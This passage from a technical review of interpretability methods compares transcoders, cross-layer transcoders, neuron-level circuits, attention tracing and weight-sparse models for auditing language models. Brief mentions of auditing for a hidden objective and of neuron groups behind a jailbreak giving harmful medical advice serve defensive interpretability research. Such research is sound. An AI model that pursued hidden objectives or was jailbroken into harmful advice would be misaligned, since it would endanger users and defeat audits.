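A transcoder could also, in principle, keep the memorizing feature and cancel the incorrect entries in its Jacobian with other features that have small activations but steep slopes. For example, at $x=1$, the feature $\text{ReLU}(10x-9.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 but a slope of 10. A sparsity penalty that grows with activation is small for this feature, even though the feature can change the Jacobian a lot. Olah found that the tanh penalty, which is closer to a count of active features, helped significantly. He also suggests penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

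Even without cheating, Olah doesn't want the transcoder's Jacobian to match the MLP's perfectly, because of superposition. Suppose a network spreads a concept over ten neurons that also represent other things. When the concept is active, the MLP responds strongly to changes in that concept, but also weakly in nine other directions because of the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that copied these side effects would need features for concepts that have nothing to do with the text. Some mismatch is therefore desirable, but nobody knows how much, so a Jacobian score is hard for an auditor to interpret.

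The penalty should also discourage depth collapse when applied to each layer of a CLT. In the XOR network, on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the second layer responds to changes in each of the four intermediate values. The collapsed CLT has no active features in that layer, so it responds to none of them, and the penalty is 4. But Olah's note reports results only for his toy model, and the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution.

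Another limit comes from the design of transcoders. If 50 features are active, the Jacobian is a sum of only 50 simple terms, however large the dictionary is. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced features with small linear transformations:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

Here $\phi$ switches each transformation on for only a few inputs, and the matrix $U_tV_t$ determines what the transformation does to those inputs. In the 18-layer model, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units did.

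But transformations are harder to interpret than transcoder features. A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, which people can label, while a transformation writes a different one for each input, so researchers also need features for its inputs and outputs. Lindsey and colleagues found some transformations with clear roles. Others responded to words like "is" or seemed redundant, such as a "France" transformation that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" one.

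### Changing how CLTs learn

The researchers who built the XOR network suggested ways to make depth collapse less rewarding for a CLT. They considered the most promising to be having the sparsity penalty add up the lengths of the vectors a feature writes to each layer, instead of using the length of the concatenated vector. If a feature writes vectors of equal length to $N$ layers, this sum grows with $N$, while the concatenated length grows with $\sqrt{N}$. For ten layers, the factor would rise from about 3.2 to 10.

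They hadn't trained a CLT this way. The commenter who tried summed lengths on Qwen 3 saw little change in how activity was spread over the layers. The commenter also found that feature strengths varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

The tanh may explain the disappointing result. Take the feature from the earlier example, which has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, with $c=1$:

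| How the penalty treats the two vectors | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Length of the concatenated vector | 0.89 |
| Sum of the two lengths, inside one tanh | 0.96 |
| A separate tanh for each layer | 1.52 |
| Two separate features | 1.52 |

If the Qwen 3 experiment put the sum inside a single tanh, as the comment suggests, most of the penalty reduction for writing to several layers remained. A separate tanh for each layer would remove that reduction completely. But a feature for a concept that persists through ten layers would then be penalized as much as ten features, and the CLT would lose its main advantage over per-layer transcoders.

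Another suggestion is to limit how far ahead a feature may write. In a network with 80 layers, a limit of five layers would reduce the sets of decoder weights from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. The researchers hadn't tested this either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs for image models relied most on features from nearby layers, which suggests that a limit might do those CLTs little harm. A limit would prevent the longest jumps but not the one in the XOR network, where the CLT skipped from one layer to the next.

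A penalty on uneven activity across layers would discourage features from crowding into the first layer, but it could also force useless features into layers that do little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) takes the opposite approach and allocates active features across layers dynamically. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 compared with a fixed allocation for each layer, but raised completeness by only 0.008. Shorter paths also raise the replacement score, so the increase doesn't show that the CLT became more faithful. Training for the score directly might make depth collapse worse, and *CLT-Forge* reports that it gave unstable, noisy results.

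Other researchers have tried to make the connections between features sparse. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. This gives a more specific account of what the MLP computed than a transcoder feature does. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* applied a similar idea to CLTs, but found cases where the dictionary missed the direction that mattered for the computation because it had split a concept into several features.

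The XOR researchers also suggested rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer. They hadn't tried this, but there is now evidence that resemblance to neurons is closely related to faithfulness.

### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many of the features were close copies of single MLP neurons. They generally count a feature as one of these "neuron features" if the directions it reads and writes both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, neuron features were much more common in late layers, where they often made up about half of all active features.

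To measure faithfulness, Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. They averaged this over 64 passages of web text. For comparison, they pruned the original MLP at each token to its most active neurons, keeping as many as the transcoder had active features.

In late layers, six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the pruned MLPs. In layer 22 of the four-billion-parameter model, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while all its other features together scored only about 0.05.

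A score of 0.3 means that, even with the best rescaling, the transcoder accounts for only about 9% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian. This figure makes the transcoder look worse than it is, because some of the Jacobian consists of side effects of superposition, and no transcoder with so few active features could match all of it. The pruned neurons got most of the way to the best possible score, but part of their advantage is built in, because their terms come from the target Jacobian itself.

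The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the widest pair of one design, each transcoder had about a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and about half of those were neuron features. Many of the remaining features in this design had moved surprisingly little from their random starting directions, which suggests that these features were partly arbitrary.

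With the JumpReLU design, which Anthropic's CLTs also use, the result was less clear. About 67,000 features recurred, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. The other recurring features presumably track something real, but Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what.

They also tried starting a transcoder's features at the directions that neurons read. After training, 92% of the features still read a direction fairly close to a neuron's, compared with 11% after a random start, and training reached the same loss faster. But features in this design tend to stay near where they start, so the 92% may partly reflect the starting point and isn't direct evidence that the transcoder became more faithful.

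Preliminary results on two small CLTs add to the concern about depth collapse. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This could mean that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, as Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect. But a feature that correctly combined computations from several layers wouldn't closely resemble any single neuron either.

The study covers only base models without mixture-of-experts layers, and its Jacobian scores measure responses to tiny changes, not to interventions such as switching a feature off. It also found that transcoder features are much better than neurons at picking out specific word pairs, such as "social security". The researchers looked for the best single feature or neuron for each of 1,500 pairs. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the pair 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly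 activated the chosen neuron almost never did. A hidden objective could depend on a concept this specific, so an auditor may have to choose between features that are easier to name and neurons that are more faithful.

### Circuits made of neurons

An auditor can avoid the transcoder by tracing the network's own neurons, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* did in Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons had looked unpromising in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the MLP's output coordinates instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

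The main test used unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb should be "like" rather than "likes". The researchers selected a circuit of neurons, set all the other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average difference in score between the correct and incorrect verbs. $M$ is the intact network, $C$ is the network with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every neuron set to its average. About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1. Disabling the circuit instead removed almost all of the preference for the correct verb.

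Neuron circuits have no error nodes for MLPs and need no dictionary that could go out of date when a developer fine-tunes the model. The method still uses an approximation to decide which neurons matter. It treats attention patterns, normalization and the neurons' nonlinearity as fixed on each prompt, much as attribution graphs do. The final tests, however, run on the original network.

The more faithful method produces results that are harder to read. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found 257 important neurons. The researchers manually chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the network's top prediction for every group except the one for "state". The connections are even harder to read, since the method needed about 100,000 of them to keep faithfulness above 80% in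 the verb task.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping and labelling. For each neuron, they measure which words in the prompt contribute to its activation and which possible next words it promotes or suppresses. They group neurons with similar profiles and have a language model describe each group. The same model or another one then predicts the profile from the description alone, and they score the description by how closely the prediction matches the measured profile.

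On the Dallas circuit, descriptions written by language models predicted which words activated a group of neurons about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779), and were better at predicting which next words a group promoted (0.812 compared with 0.648). But the system generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the best score, which gives it an advantage over the human labels. For the group that promotes "Austin", the human label was much better at predicting the input words. Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that produced harmful medical advice, and could steer the model with them. This is closer to an audit than the Dallas comparison is, though a good description of what activates a group doesn't show why the network uses it.

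### Tracing attention

A more faithful substitute for the MLPs still wouldn't explain why the model attended to some tokens and not others. Researchers have also tried replacing attention layers with sparse, readable substitutes, but they then have to check whether those are faithful too.

The original weights offer another way in. Leaving out scaling and position information, an attention head's score for a pair of positions is $x_i^\top W x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the two positions. Researchers can split the matrix $W$ into simpler parts by singular value decomposition:

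$$x_i^\top W x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

Each term is large only if the two vectors have large components along a matching pair of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$. If one pair accounts for most of the score, a researcher can look for the earlier parts of the network that wrote along those directions. In the Aunt Sally example, this could show whether information about the word "Aunt" drew attention to "Sally".

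*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals behind each attention decision from a single run, without a replacement model. The signals are unlabeled, so someone still has to work out what they represent. An auditor would also have to combine this trace with one through the MLPs to get a complete account.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the network itself. After further training to make attention sparse, a version of GPT-2 completed sentences like "John gave a pen to" with a much simpler circuit of attention heads. But the circuit belongs to the retrained model, so it is direct evidence about a deployed model only if the developer deploys that model.

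### Networks built to be readable

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) intervenes during training by forcing most of a model's weights to zero. On a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Removing only a circuit's parts severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in such models could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

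Training with sparse weights reduces a model's capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes the models as retaining "some language modeling capability", which is far less than the systems that most need auditing have. Comparing models with similar training loss also leaves out how much more compute it may take to reach that loss with sparse weights.

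Less extreme kinds of sparsity are already common. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use only some of their MLP neurons on each token, which may make the neurons more specific. In the word-pair test, neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 succeeded 20.1% of the time, far more often than in the ordinary models. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders for such models, because a transcoder would have to be several times wider than an already very large set of neurons.

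Researchers can also use sparse networks to test how well transcoders recover a known mechanism. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors. Transcoders found these vectors more accurately than sparse autoencoders, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher. Researchers could similarly test a modified CLT before using it on a model whose mechanisms they don't know.

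For models that already exist, OpenAI's researchers propose training a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two at different layers. Training requires good predictions even when the computation switches between sparse and ordinary layers. This makes it harder for the sparse model to rely on a shortcut, because the original's later layers have to be able to use its intermediate results. But the sparse model is still a replacement, so an auditor would need to test its circuits on the original network.
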